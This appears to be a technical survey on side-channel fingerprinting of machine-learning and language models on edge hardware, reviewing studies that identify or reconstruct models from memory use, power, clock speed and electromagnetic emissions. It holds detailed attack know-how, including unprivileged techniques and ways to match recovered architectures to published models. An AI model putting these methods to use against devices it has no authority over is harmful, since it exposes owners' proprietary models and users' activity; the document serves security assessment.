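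These results are relevant to anyone running a language model on a Jetson, but the abstract gives few of the details needed to judge them. It doesn't specify the devices, the models, the features the classifier used, how the traces were split between training and testing, or the method's accuracy on unseen models. The number of families also matters, because 95% among three families is a weaker result than 95% among ten. "Unseen" presumably means new members of known families, as in the image study, because a classifier can only return labels from its training data.

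The weight formats and context settings would be especially useful to know. Models in the same family can differ greatly in size. At 4.5 bits per weight, Llama 3.2 3B takes about 1.8 GB, much closer to Qwen2.5 3B at 1.74 GB than to Llama 3.2 1B at 0.695 GB. A classifier could identify known models by how much memory each one takes. To recognise a new member of a family, it would need a feature the members share, such as the way their memory use rises during loading. If the researchers ran every model in a family under the same settings, those settings could have produced the shared pattern.

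The scaling step from the image study may also need to change. Suppose a board uses 1,000 MB when idle and its memory use rises to 1,695 MB with Llama or 1,868 MB with Qwen. Rescaling makes both traces run from 0 to 1, which removes the difference in size. Subtracting the idle reading instead would preserve that difference. If the model has been running for hours and the runtime reserved its cache at the start, memory use is almost flat, and rescaling also stretches small fluctuations from other programs to fill the whole range. An assessor should try both methods.

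### A test with 20 language models

There is still little evidence on language models. Chaudhuri and colleagues noted in 2025 that fingerprinting research had mostly dealt with simpler networks and that transformers, the design behind today's language models, remained relatively unexplored. *InferNet* (2023) covered 21 families of conventional networks and reported 100% accuracy from complete GPU profiles. These profiles recorded totals for a whole run rather than changes over time, but they included the names of the routines that the GPU had executed, which reveal far more than a memory total. Patwari and colleagues state that nvprof, the profiling tool *InferNet* used, is not available for Jetson boards.

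The closest test on current small models is in *PAGE404*, published in October 2026. It used NVIDIA's GH200, a server chip that combines a processor and a GPU, each with its own memory. When a GPU program repeatedly reads the same block of the processor's memory, the driver moves that block to the GPU. Different users' programs share the driver, so the move takes longer when someone else's program is allocating memory or starting work on the GPU. The researchers' program repeatedly triggered and timed these moves. It needed only ordinary user rights and ran in a separate partition of the GPU, which should have isolated it from the other users.

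The researchers recorded 100 traces for each of 20 language models. Each trace contained about 120,000 timings over 48 seconds. They split the traces into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. A random forest reached an average F1 of 91.9%, and LightGBM, another method based on decision trees, reached 93.7%.

The list of models included Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma 3 1B, which people run on edge devices. It also included a German translation model and several older models with a quite different structure, and sizes ranged from about 0.1 to 3 billion parameters. Models this varied are easier to tell apart than a set of similar chat models.

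The researchers also trained a classifier on one provider's GH200 and tested it on another provider's, which had different driver and software versions. Accuracy was 72%, far above chance. They take this as evidence that the traces reflect the models' own structure, but the classifier mislabeled more than a quarter of the traces even though both machines had the same type of chip. The 72% is only roughly comparable with the 93.7%, because this test used a different classifier and different features.

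Even 72% may be optimistic for a real attack. The researchers standardised each feature separately for each machine, apparently using traces from all 20 models. If a target device only ever runs one model, an observer would not have traces of the others from that device.

The attack can't be used unchanged on a Jetson, because the processor and GPU share one memory and the driver doesn't need to move data between two. The test still shows that timing matters, because the features for the second machine came from the burst of activity while a model was loading, and an observer who arrived later would miss it. Patwari and colleagues' program also reloaded the model for every picture. If a device loads its model once and then runs for weeks, an observer may have to wait for a restart.

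Loading times can also be ambiguous. On the GPU of an Orin NX, Liu and colleagues measured 2.00 seconds for Llama 3.2 1B and 2.09 seconds for Qwen2.5 1.5B. On the same board's main processor, Gemma-2 2B took 1.17 seconds to load, while the larger Qwen2.5 3B took 0.84. The effect of power settings was larger than some of these differences between models. On the AGX Orin, switching from the fastest mode to a low-power mode lengthened Gemma's loading time from 2.3 to 3.2 seconds.

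### What memory use can and cannot separate

Memory use separates models well when their sizes differ and the observer knows what settings the owner runs them with. If the observer doesn't know the settings, two different models can appear to use nearly the same amount of memory. Qwen2.5 1.5B at 4.5 bits per weight, with a cache for 4,096 tokens, needs about 985 MB. Llama 3.2 1B at the same precision, with a cache for 8,192 tokens, needs about 963 MB. Both are ordinary settings, and the 22 MB difference is smaller than the swing Patwari and colleagues caused with their 50 MB block.

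Processor and GPU load may help with such cases, mainly by showing when a reply starts and stops. The percentages themselves are probably less useful for language models, because a runtime tends to keep its assigned processor cores busy whichever model it runs.

Two fine-tunes of one base model are a much harder case, because versions with the same layers and weight format take up the same amount of memory. A separate LoRA adapter does add a little. It places two thin matrices beside each weight matrix that it modifies, so for a matrix with m inputs and n outputs, an adapter of rank r (its inner width) adds:

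extra weights = r × (m + n)

For Llama 3.2 1B, a rank-16 adapter on the query and value matrices of all 16 layers adds about 1.7 million weights, or 3.4 MB at 16 bits each. That is 0.5% of the memory the 4.5-bit model takes. An observer with very clean readings might notice an adapter, but another adapter of the same rank on the same matrices would add the same amount.

The 20 models tested happened to include Qwen3-0.6B and a French fine-tune of it, Kurakura AI's *Luth-0.6B-Instruct*. Kurakura AI retrained the whole model and merged the result with the original, which leaves the dimensions unchanged. The overall accuracy doesn't show whether the classifier could distinguish the two. A classifier that guessed between them and labelled the other 18 models perfectly would be 95% accurate, slightly above the actual result. Only the separate scores for these two models would show how often the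 classifier confused them.

Fine-tuning may do little to hide the parent model, though. Patwari and colleagues tested image models adapted to choose between 10 answers instead of 1,000, which meant replacing the final layer. They also used smaller pictures. The original classifier's accuracy on known families fell to 71.7%. It got every AlexNet trace wrong, which alone would lower accuracy by about 14 points because the test had seven families. Its accuracy on the other six was about 84%. The smaller pictures may have caused part of the drop. Fine-tuning a language model usually keeps the same layers and form of input, so the parent should be easier to recognise.

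An assessor can check a pair by running the base model and the fine-tune alternately, with the same runtime, weight format, context setting and prompts. Identification accuracy should then be close to 50%. If it is much higher, the assessor has probably overlooked a difference between the two copies, such as an adapter or a different file layout. The next step is to repeat the test with the owner's actual settings. A clinic's fine-tune may run with a long system prompt and an unusually large cache, and an observer who has seen that combination before could recognise the clinic's application even if they couldn't tell its weights from the base model's.

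## Testing identification from power, temperature and clock-speed readings

Two models that need the same amount of memory can still make a chip work differently. Those differences can show up in power, temperature and clock speed, so these readings might help distinguish models that look the same in memory readings. On most devices, ordinary programs can read at least one of the three. However, the main published tests used translation models and image classifiers, so their accuracy figures don't apply directly to chat models such as Llama and Qwen.

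### How software can learn about power

A chip uses power each time its transistors switch. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the standard formula:

power = α × C × V² × f

Here α is the fraction of transistors that are switching, C is the electrical load they drive, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. A model's operations affect α, and the device adjusts V and f to suit the workload. Chips also leak current when nothing switches, and they leak more when hot, so the same model can draw more power on a warm device.

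The simplest way to measure a device's power use is to read its built-in sensors. GPUs and many embedded boards measure their own current, power and temperature, and the operating system often makes the readings available to any program. Intel processors report energy use through an interface called RAPL. Linux restricted access to RAPL after researchers used it to recover encryption keys, as Fu, Liu and colleagues recount in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026).

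Clock speed is a less direct clue. Processors lower their voltage and frequency when they are lightly loaded or near a power or heat limit, a technique called dynamic voltage and frequency scaling. Taneja, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Hot Pixels*, found that ordinary programs could read the frequency on every platform they studied. Apple also let programs read power and temperature, while Google allowed power readings but restricted temperature. Frequency readings can sometimes be used when power readings are blocked. According to *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), an attack called DeepTheft recovered the structure of neural networks from about 1,000 RAPL power readings a second, and the same method can learn from frequency readings instead.

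A program can also detect a change in power without reading any sensor, by timing its own work. Suppose a chip may draw at most 10 watts. A language model and a small test program would together draw 12 watts at full speed, or 13 watts with a different model, so the chip has to slow down. Voltage rises roughly in step with frequency, which makes power roughly proportional to the cube of frequency, according to *PELM* (2026). This gives:

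share of full speed = (power limit ÷ power at full speed)^(1/3)

The chip runs at 94.1% of full speed with the first model and 91.6% with the second. Work that takes the test program 100 microseconds at full speed takes 106.3 microseconds with the first model and 109.1 with the second. An 8% difference in power thus produces a 2.7% difference in time, which the program can measure by repeating the work thousands of times.

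The most useful reading depends on what limits the device's speed. Taneja and colleagues ran loops of integer and floating-point additions on Apple's M1 chip. In a MacBook Air, which has no fan, the chip reached about 91°C and slowed to 3.0 GHz for the integer loop and 2.8 GHz for the floating-point one. In a Mac Mini, which has a fan, both loops ran at 3.2 GHz, so clock speed could not distinguish them, but their power draw still differed, at 13.7 and 11.8 watts.

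Phones also tend to reach a heat limit first, but heat takes time to build up. On the M1, the slowdown began after 300 to 3,000 seconds, depending on the instruction. A phone could finish a short reply long before then.

### Power and temperature on a GPU

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested power and temperature readings together in an attack called Energon. They began with a laptop GPU, the GTX 1660 Ti, and a small translation model they had built. The model had an encoder, which reads the whole source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation word by word. Power rose to about 6 watts while the encoder ran, then climbed in steps to about 20 watts while the decoder ran. Models with more layers produced more steps. An image model on the same GPU drew a steady 27.5 watts.

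The team attributed the steps to the decoder, which had a longer sequence to process with each new word. A chat model running under llama.cpp would probably not show the same steps, because it uses a KV cache. GPUs also take a moment to raise their clock speed after being idle, which could explain part of the climb.

All of Energon's identification results came from a different GPU, the A40, which is designed for servers. The researchers ran each model continuously for 120 seconds and read power and temperature about seven times a second, which gave roughly 840 readings of each measurement per run. They used NVIDIA's ordinary monitoring tool, without administrator rights. They let the GPU cool to 28°C before every recording and collected 100 traces per model, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. The classifier was a small neural network with three convolutional layers, which look for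 short patterns in the readings.

The language test covered eight pretrained models: four sizes of Google's T5, two of Meta's NLLB translation models, one MarianMT model and Google's MADLAD-400. Over five rounds of training and testing, the classifier identified the model's family with 89% accuracy on average and 95% in the best round. Since half of the models were T5s, a classifier that labeled every model T5 would score 50%. The family labels also reflect publishers as much as designs, because MADLAD-400 is labeled separately from T5 but uses the same architecture.

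Chaudhuri and colleagues also tried to infer the number of layers and attention heads, which would help an attacker build a substitute model. They report 100% accuracy for the number of heads in T5 models and the number of layers in Meta's two models. However, each T5 size has a different number of heads, and the sizes range from about 60 million to 3 billion parameters, so the classifier only had to tell small models from large ones. Meta's two models also differ in size by a factor of about two.

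A test with nine custom models is somewhat more informative, because several had the same number of layers but different numbers of heads. The classifier identified the number of heads with 100% accuracy. It then identified the number of layers with 100% accuracy among models with 8 or 32 heads, and 96.25% among those with 16. If the models with more heads were also wider, size could again explain much of this accuracy. On eight vision models, accuracy in identifying the model family was 91.25% at best and 84.75% on average.

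Running other programs on the GPU made little difference to family identification. With a matrix multiplication running alongside the model, average accuracy was 89.25%. Accuracy was 92% for Meta's layers and 87% for T5's heads, so the 100% reported in the abstract for noisy conditions may refer to the best rounds. With three or four programs running, accuracy fell only slightly. In a comparison of different kinds of background work, a large matrix multiplication lowered family accuracy by 4%.

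These results look much better than the 16.9% that Patwari and colleagues measured under interference, but the difference may come from the training rather than from the readings. Patwari and colleagues trained their classifier without interference, and Chaudhuri and colleagues don't specify whether they trained theirs with background work.

Energon is meant to work across a card's partitions, but this couldn't be tested on the A40, which doesn't support them. Fu and colleagues have since shown on an A100, which does, that an account with ordinary rights can read the whole card's power while a model runs inside a partition.

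Conditions on an edge device would be less favourable. A home assistant might generate text for five seconds and then sit idle, and its chip might already be warm. A classifier trained only on traces starting at 28°C could do badly on a device that starts at 50°C. How much temperature contributed is also unclear, because the classifier received the power and temperature readings together. Temperature lags behind power, so it probably adds little information in a short recording.

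### Current sensors on embedded boards

Some embedded boards measure the current going to each major component. In *AmpereBleed*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues used the current sensors on a ZCU102, a board that combines ARM processor cores with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure. The FPGA ran 39 image models from seven families. A program with ordinary rights read the sensors through hwmon, the standard Linux interface for hardware monitoring, where readings updated every 35 milliseconds. The researchers then tested whether a random forest could identify the exact model from five seconds of readings.

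| Reading | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FPGA current | 99.7% |
| FPGA power | 98.9% |
| Memory current | 95.8% |
| Current to the main processor cores | 83.7% |
| Current to the processor's low-power section | 55.7% |
| FPGA voltage | 11.6% |
| Guessing | 2.6% |

Current did slightly better than power because the sensor reports current more finely, to the nearest milliamp, but rounds power to steps of 25 milliwatts. Voltage did badly because the board holds it nearly constant. Even one second of FPGA current readings was enough for 98.0% accuracy. However, the training and test traces came from the same board, so the results don't show whether a classifier trained on one board would work on another.

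Memory current may be the most relevant reading for language models, since decoding depends heavily on memory. But the 95.8% result is probably due largely to the image models differing widely in how much data they fetch. Two language models of similar size would both keep the memory busy almost all the time.

Liu and Wang's *Model Extraction Attack against On-device Deep Learning with Power Side Channel* reports success rates on a Jetson Nano of up to 96.7% in a closed-world test and 87.5% in an open-world test, where the device may run a model the classifier has never seen. Open-world results are unusual in this field. The abstract doesn't specify the models, how the researchers measured power, or how they scored answers for unknown models, so the 87.5% figure is hard to interpret.

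A product may not have the same sensors as its development kit. *Enabling DVFS Side-Channel Attacks for Neural Network Fingerprinting in Edge Inference Services* (Malan, Peluso and colleagues, 2023) points out that manufacturers often leave current sensors out of production boards. An assessor should therefore check which sensors the finished product has. The paper also cites an earlier attack that used GPU power sensors and identified the right architecture only 64.17% of the time.

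### Clock speeds on a Raspberry Pi and a Jetson

Malan and colleagues ran the test closest to ordinary edge hardware, measuring clock speed instead of using current sensors. They ran 12 image classifiers with 8-bit weights on the main processors of a Raspberry Pi 4 (an ARM Cortex-A72) and a Jetson TX2 (an ARM Cortex-A57). The observer could send pictures to the model and had a program on the device that read the clock frequency every 10 milliseconds with ordinary user rights.

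Sending one picture straight after another did not distinguish the models. A part of Linux called the governor sets the clock speed, mainly according to how much of the time the processor is busy. Under constant requests, every model kept the processor busy enough for the governor to set the top speed, so the traces overlapped.

The researchers therefore added a pause after each response. If the processor works only while answering, then approximately:

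share of time busy = response time ÷ (response time + pause)

On the Pi at full speed, the smallest model took 4.7 milliseconds per picture and the largest took 119.6. With a 20-millisecond pause between pictures, the processor would be busy 19% of the time with the smallest model and 86% with the largest. The "conservative" governor raises the frequency one step at a time while the processor is busy more than, say, 80% of the time, so it would keep raising the frequency only for the largest model.

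Each trace included ten seconds at each pause length (5, 20, 50 and 100 milliseconds). The team recorded 50 training traces and 50 test traces per model under each governor, and trained a separate classifier for every combination of board and governor. Random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

| Governor | Raspberry Pi 4 | Jetson TX2 |
|---|---|---|
| conservative | 99.7% | 83.5% |
| ondemand | 99.0% | 94.5% |
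| schedutil | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| interactive | not available | 92.3% |

Accuracy depended partly on how often the governor updated the frequency. On the Pi, the conservative, ondemand and schedutil governors all updated it every 10 milliseconds. On the TX2, accuracy was lower than on the Pi with conservative and ondemand, which updated only every 300 milliseconds, and higher with schedutil, which updated every half-millisecond. A program with ordinary rights can read which governor is active, so an observer would know which classifier to use.

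Most of the errors involved models with similar response times. On the TX2, for instance, the classifier often confused two MobileNets that took 21.0 and 20.3 milliseconds. The frequency trace seems to be largely an indirect measure of response time.

This method would need much longer pauses between replies for a language model. If a reply takes five seconds, a 100-millisecond pause still leaves the processor busy 98% of the time. With pauses of several seconds, the governor would raise the frequency when a reply began and lower it afterwards, so the trace would show little more than how long each reply took. An observer who sends the prompts can already time the replies, so the trace would be more useful to an app monitoring someone else's conversation.

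Phones may reveal even less. A phone's NPU runs language models at its maximum frequency by default, according to *EnerInfer* (2026). The main processor and GPU change speed, but in fairly coarse steps. *Dissecting the Impact of Mobile DVFS Governors on LLM Inference Performance* (2025) lists 18 frequencies for the main processor in Google's Pixel 7 and 12 for its GPU.

### Turning power differences into timing differences

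An observer who cannot read power or frequency can still use the slowdown from a power limit. *Architectural Whispers* (Nazari, Fang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with 20 models from eight families. Sixteen classified images, two divided images into regions, and two were BERT models that classified text. The researchers ran all 20 models on two Intel processors and on an AMD processor with an NVIDIA GPU.

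While a model processed a batch of 1,000 inputs, the observer's program ran short loops of arithmetic. The program could run on a different processor core from the model. It used six kinds of loop, each with its own power demand. One recording consisted of a series of 20,000 timings for each kind of loop, and each timing covered 10,000 repetitions. The researchers used 160 recordings per model for training and 40 for testing.

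The timings depend on the model only when the chip exceeds its power limit, and the researchers made it do so in two ways. With administrator rights (Ring 0), they lowered the limit to 65–80% of the lowest power they had measured for any pairing of model and loop. With ordinary rights (Ring 3), they left the limit unchanged and ran heavy arithmetic on at least two-thirds of the idle cores.

| Task and access | Intel Xeon W-2135 | Intel Xeon E5-2650 v2 | AMD EPYC 7302 with GPU | Mean |
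|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family of known model, administrator | 100% | 99% | 90% | 96.3% |
| Family of known model, ordinary | 93% | 91% | 83% | 89.0% |
| Exact known model, administrator | 99% | 95% | 88% | 94.0% |
| Exact known model, ordinary | 90% | 84% | 77% | 83.7% |
| Family of unseen model, administrator | 92% | 91% | 89% | 90.7% |
| Family of unseen model, ordinary | 86% | 84% | 81% | 83.7% |

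The paper gives both 96% and 98% as the accuracy for known families. The 96% is the mean of the three administrator scores in the first row. The 98% supposedly describes the same task, but it doesn't match any simple average of these scores, and only the two Intel results with administrator rights are that high. The mean for an app with ordinary rights is 89%.

The scores for unseen models are probably a little too high, because at least four of the 11 unseen models had the same layers as one in the training set. For example, one was the original DistilBERT, and the classifier had trained on a fine-tuned copy of it. Often, the classifier confused BERT and the vision transformers, which Nazari and colleagues attribute to their shared transformer design. Chat models resemble one another more closely than BERT resembles a vision transformer.

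Nazari and colleagues run arithmetic on two-thirds of the idle cores, though they describe their approach as passive. On a small device, this extra load would generate heat and drain the battery, and the owner might notice. They tested only workstation and server processors with power ratings of 95 to 155 watts. An edge version would have to push a phone or single-board computer over its own limit without stopping the model from working normally.

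### What to expect from chat models

Llama, Qwen and most other chat models are decoder-only, meaning that the same layers process the prompt (prefill) and write the reply (decoding). Existing power measurements of these models suggest how well identification might work. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power use of Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 on server GPUs about ten times a second to study electricity demand. Prefill produced a short peak, and decoding produced a longer stretch at lower power. However, Cai and colleagues found that power rose slightly when decoding began on a phone's main processor. A classifier trained on one kind of chip could therefore learn the wrong pattern for another.

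In Wang and colleagues' recordings, larger models drew more power until the GPU reached its power limit. Beyond that point, extra work made requests take longer but did not increase power. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for small models on an RTX 4060 Ti, a desktop graphics card. Most peaked at similar power, and only the smallest peaked lower. Idle power ranged from 12 to 26 watts, partly because the models occupied different amounts of graphics memory. An observer can often read memory use directly.

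If two models draw similar power, the observer has to tell them apart by how long they draw it. At the fastest speeds Cai and colleagues measured on a Xiaomi 15, a 256-token reply would take 3.7 seconds with Llama 3.2 1B and 4.7 seconds with Qwen2.5 1.5B. Even seven readings a second would show the difference. But Llama would also take 4.7 seconds to write 333 tokens, so the observer needs to know the reply's length in tokens.

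Measuring the time between individual tokens would remove that ambiguity. At the same speeds, Llama produces a token every 14 milliseconds and Qwen every 19. To follow a repeating pattern, a sensor needs at least two readings per repetition, which means one every 7 milliseconds for Llama. The sensors on the ZCU102 update every 35 milliseconds by default, which is too slow for either model. Only an administrator can shorten the interval, to as little as 2 milliseconds. RAPL would be fast enough on an Intel device that still allows access to it.

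Other readings from the same monitoring tools may identify language models more easily. Fu and colleagues' Veiled Pathways attack identified the language model on a server GPU from the amount of data moving between the GPU and the rest of the machine. This approach wouldn't apply directly to a Jetson, because its CPU and GPU share memory.

The prompt can also change the power trace of some models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many blocks, and the text determines which. Fu and colleagues used such differences to infer a person's age from GPU power, even though the requests they measured contained only public text. A classifier trained on a handful of prompts might therefore learn to recognise the prompts instead of the model.

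An assessor can test whether power readings improve identification, and by how much, by training one classifier on memory readings alone and another on memory and power readings together. Both should use the same recordings, made with varied prompts and reply lengths on a device in its normal case and at its normal temperature. The most useful models to test are pairs that are hard to tell apart by memory readings, such as Llama and Qwen copies configured so that their memory use differs by only a few megabytes.

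## Testing identification from electromagnetic emissions

Built-in power sensors are usually too slow to follow a language model from one token to the next, and the device's owner can stop programs from reading them. A magnetic probe or a radio receiver can take millions of readings a second and needs no access to the device's software. On a Raspberry Pi, a probe recorded a language model's layers clearly enough to count them. However, all the results from several metres away come from desktop graphics cards, and most are for image models.

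### Why a processor radiates

When the current in a wire changes, so does the magnetic field around it. A processor's current changes constantly because heavy operations switch more transistors than light ones. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) used this effect to detect the boundaries between a network's operations from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. The GPU finishes one operation before it starts the next, and idles briefly in between. The current in the cable drops during each pause, which causes a sharp dip in the magnetic field.

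The field around a cable fades within a short distance. Signals that travel further come from parts that switch at a regular, high rate, such as the memory clock, the voltage regulators and the circuits that refresh the memory. These parts act as small, unintended radio transmitters. Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), describe the radiated signal as a product:

radiated signal(t) = carrier(t) × model activity(t)

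The carrier is the regular oscillation of the clock or regulator. Model activity, which is mainly how heavily the model is using memory at time t, makes the carrier stronger or weaker, as a voice does in AM radio. The carrier oscillates millions or billions of times a second, while memory use changes far more slowly, as the model moves from one operation to the next. A receiver can therefore remove the carrier and keep only the changes in its strength.

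Xiao and colleagues compared the radio signal from a graphics card with a log of the card's memory reads and writes. The two rose and fell together but differed in the details, because arithmetic and control circuits also affect the emissions.

For a language model, the strength of the emissions should change as predicted earlier, with one pulse per layer and a longer burst at the end of each token.

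### Near-field and far-field measurement

A near-field probe sits within millimetres or centimetres of the source, where the signal is strong and the observer can aim the probe at one part of the chip. A far-field antenna can be in another room, but it picks up a much weaker signal, mixed with emissions from the rest of the computer and from transmitters such as Wi-Fi routers.

The recording method affects how much detail the traces keep. Alhalawani and colleagues took about 500 million readings a second with a probe under a Raspberry Pi 5. Xiao and colleagues took 8 million a second with an antenna, then averaged them down to 10,000 a second to reduce noise.

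Xiao and colleagues measured emissions at 5 GHz, usually from 1 metre away. At that frequency, the far field of a 30 cm graphics card would begin 3 metres away, so their antenna may have been in the outer near field. An antenna still works there because signals already travel as waves.

A sensible first test is to hold a probe against the board while the device runs at its normal clock speed. If the model's layers are not visible in that signal, an antenna across the room is unlikely to reveal them. If they are visible, the assessor can move an antenna back step by step and record the distance at which identification fails.

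### From a power cable to an edge GPU

Maia and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor, which takes 47,000 readings a second, within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable. They trained a neural network to label each reading with the operation that was running, and 96.8% of the labels were right on a Titan V graphics card. Convolutions, the main operation in image models, were easy to recognise and made up about three-quarters of the readings. Short or rare operations were harder, and the F1 score for one of them, average pooling, was only 50%.

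They then recovered the exact sequence of operations in 40 of 64 randomly generated networks. They also trained the system on one GTX 1080 card and tested it on another, in a different computer. The average F1 was 94.5%, so small differences between two cards of the same type seem to matter little. Results were much less reliable when the training data came only from other types of GPU.

In 2022, Liang, Zhan and colleagues (*CLAIRVOYANCE*) moved the receiver 2 metres away, and then behind a 16 cm drywall partition. They tuned it to 1,700 MHz, one-eighth of the RTX 2080's memory data transfer rate. Manufacturers vary such clock frequencies slightly to spread the emissions over a range of frequencies and help products meet interference limits. Liang and colleagues recorded the pattern of variation on a card they controlled and used it to reverse the spreading.

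After this correction, they could recognise the main layers of two image models, VGG16 and ResNet18, by eye. They estimated each layer's settings from its duration. They could not distinguish the layers when the inputs were small, such as a batch of three 28 × 28 images. They call the work preliminary and give no overall accuracy.

*CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) applied the method to a Jetson Nano. The researchers held a probe above the chip while the Nano ran 15 well-known image model designs, and trained a classifier to recognise them. It identified the correct design for 99% of 900 test traces, compared with 6.7% for guessing. The test models had different random weights from the training models, so the classifier could recognise a design regardless of its weights. Designs from the same family, such as the three DenseNets, produced similar patterns that differed mainly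 in length.

The test conditions favoured identification. The same board supplied the training and test traces, and a signal from the board marked the start of each run. The researchers also slowed the GPU to 76 MHz, about one-twelfth of its normal maximum, which made each operation longer and easier to record.

Later work on edge hardware did more than recognise known designs. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) recovered weights from image models on edge GPUs. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) recovered the type and settings of every layer in models, including previously unrecorded ones, running on Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for neural networks. It built reference recordings during the attack rather than training a classifier in advance, according to the abstract on NC State News. NC State News' *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing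 AI Models* gives the accuracy as 99.91%, which presumably describes the layer settings, since the attack does not recover weights.

### ModelSpy's reconstruction of unseen networks

Xiao and colleagues' system, ModelSpy, reconstructs a network's layers from several metres away. Its receiver, a software-defined radio with an antenna, fits in a 20-litre backpack. The team tuned it to 5 GHz, just below the Wi-Fi band. The memory clocks of the cards they tested run above 6 GHz, but the emissions spread widely enough to appear at 5 GHz.

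Training such a system on radio recordings alone takes a lot of work, because someone has to match each part of a recording to the layer that produced it. NVIDIA's profiling software can log a card's memory activity together with the current layer, so these traces need no manual matching. The team therefore trained ModelSpy on memory traces first, then fine-tuned it on a smaller set of radio recordings. The attacker needs the profiler only on their own computer.

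The researchers generated 2,820 networks and ran each one ten times on each of five desktop graphics cards: the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. Of these 141,000 runs, 115,000 supplied only memory traces. The other 26,000 supplied radio recordings, half for fine-tuning and half for testing. ModelSpy had not been trained on the 260 test networks, but they came from the same families and random generator as the training networks.

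ModelSpy first labels each moment of a recording with a layer type, a step called layer segmentation. It then estimates the hyperparameters, which are settings such as a layer's width. From 1 metre away, it labelled 97.6% of moments and estimated 94.0% of hyperparameters correctly. Without the memory traces, the scores were 92.5% and about 86%.

The 97.6% gives long layers more weight than short ones, because it counts moments instead of layers. Xiao and colleagues also used a stricter measure:

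sequence error = layers to insert, delete or replace ÷ layers in the true network

The average was 0.14, or about 14 corrections for a network of 100 layers. For ResNet-101, a deep image model, it was 0.20. The reconstructions were therefore close to the real networks but often not exact.

The team tested other conditions on the RTX 3060 Ti, with 100 test networks for each.

| Condition | Layer segmentation | Hyperparameters |
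|---|---|---|
| 1 m, no obstacle | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| 5 m | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi router 1 m from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| TensorFlow models, trained only on PyTorch | 66.9% | 65.3% |
| TensorFlow models, trained on both | 95.0% | 91.5% |

Xiao and colleagues report a working range of up to 6 metres, but their main accuracy figures are for 1 metre. At 7 metres, layer segmentation fell to 42.3%. Wood, concrete and glass walls made surprisingly little difference.

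The software running the model affected identification much more than a wall did. PyTorch and TensorFlow carry out the same layer in different ways, and an identification system trained on one did badly on the other. An observer of an edge device would probably face the same problem with llama.cpp and MNN, and could reduce it by training on recordings of both.

The results also depended on the type of card. When Xiao and colleagues trained on one card and tested on another from the same generation, layer segmentation averaged 91.6% for the 30 series and 85.5% for the 40 series. When they trained on one generation and tested on the other, it averaged 70.5%. A Jetson differs from these cards far more than they differ from one another, so an observer would almost certainly have to collect new training data on one.

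### Transformers and chat models

ModelSpy's tests included some transformers. For variants of BERT, which reads a whole text at once, the average sequence error was 0.093, lower than for the ResNets. Hyperparameter accuracy for transformer layers was at least 89.6%. The hyperparameters included layer width and the number of attention heads, which both help identify a language model.

A chat model on an edge device, however, generates one token at a time, usually for one user, while the networks in the test processed image-sized inputs in batches of 64 to 784. Large batches keep a GPU busy and make each layer take longer to run. The closest equivalent in a chat model is prefill with a long prompt.

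Xiao and colleagues also show recordings of Llama and of a model they label ChatGPT. They argue that ModelSpy could extend to such models, since it can detect their attention and feed-forward blocks. They did not measure how accurately it would reconstruct either model. OpenAI does not release ChatGPT's weights, so the recording labeled ChatGPT presumably comes from another GPT model.

Decoding may be too fast for ModelSpy to measure each layer in detail. On the 102 GB/s Jetson in the earlier example, the device reads one layer of a 4-bit Llama 3.2 1B in about 0.34 milliseconds. ModelSpy averages its readings down to one every 0.1 milliseconds, which leaves only three or four per layer. That might be enough to count the layers, but hardly enough to measure the parts of each one. An observer could keep more of the original 8 million readings a second, but would also keep more noise.

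A Raspberry Pi is slower and so easier to follow. Alhalawani and colleagues found that the final scoring step, which reads roughly 215 MB of weights, took about 22.5 milliseconds on a Pi 5 at a reduced clock speed. At the same rate, one layer would take about 3.6 milliseconds, long enough for 36 of ModelSpy's averaged readings.

An observer can also reduce random noise by averaging repeated passes through the model. A 256-token reply contains about 255 nearly identical passes, and averaging n recordings reduces the noise by a factor of √n, or about 16 in this case. The observer has to line the passes up first. Alhalawani and colleagues suggest that an observer without their trigger signal could do this by matching each pass against a known pattern.

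Horvath and colleagues describe their far-field recordings of Llama 3.2 1B in *Kraken* as exploratory. The only "hyperparameter" they saw in the signal, besides the number of generated tokens, was the batch size (how many inputs the model processed together). Both describe a particular run, not the model's design. They did not try to recover the number or width of the layers, and their planned attack assumes the attacker has already identified the architecture.

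The measurement from 100 cm away, through glass, tested whether an attacker could recover the model's weights. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a group, and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 possible values. They used 2 million recordings, from 4,000 inputs repeated 500 times each. In three tests, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. They conclude that exploiting the leak is "not yet practical".

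This result is most relevant to identifying fine-tuned models, which can have exactly the same layers as their parents. It suggests that the emissions contain some information that could distinguish such models, even from a metre away. But an observer of a real device would have far fewer than 2 million controlled recordings.

Horvath and colleagues also chose a difficult signal, the emissions at the frequency of the GPU's core clock, because they expected these to depend more closely on the weights. Emissions at the memory's frequency were much stronger in their tests, and someone who only wants to identify the architecture could use those instead.

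### From a recovered architecture to a model's name

The classifier in the Jetson Nano study selects a model from a list, so it requires recordings of every candidate. ModelSpy instead produces a description of the model, such as a sequence of layers with their widths, and requires examples of each type of layer but not of the complete model.

To turn that description into a name, an observer can compare it with the configuration files that publishers release with open models. These files list the number of layers, their width, the number of attention heads and the size of the vocabulary. A recovered description will probably contain errors, so the observer should look for the closest match. One simple measure adds the relative errors in two dimensions:

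mismatch = |recovered layers − published layers| ÷ published layers + |recovered width − published width| ÷ published width

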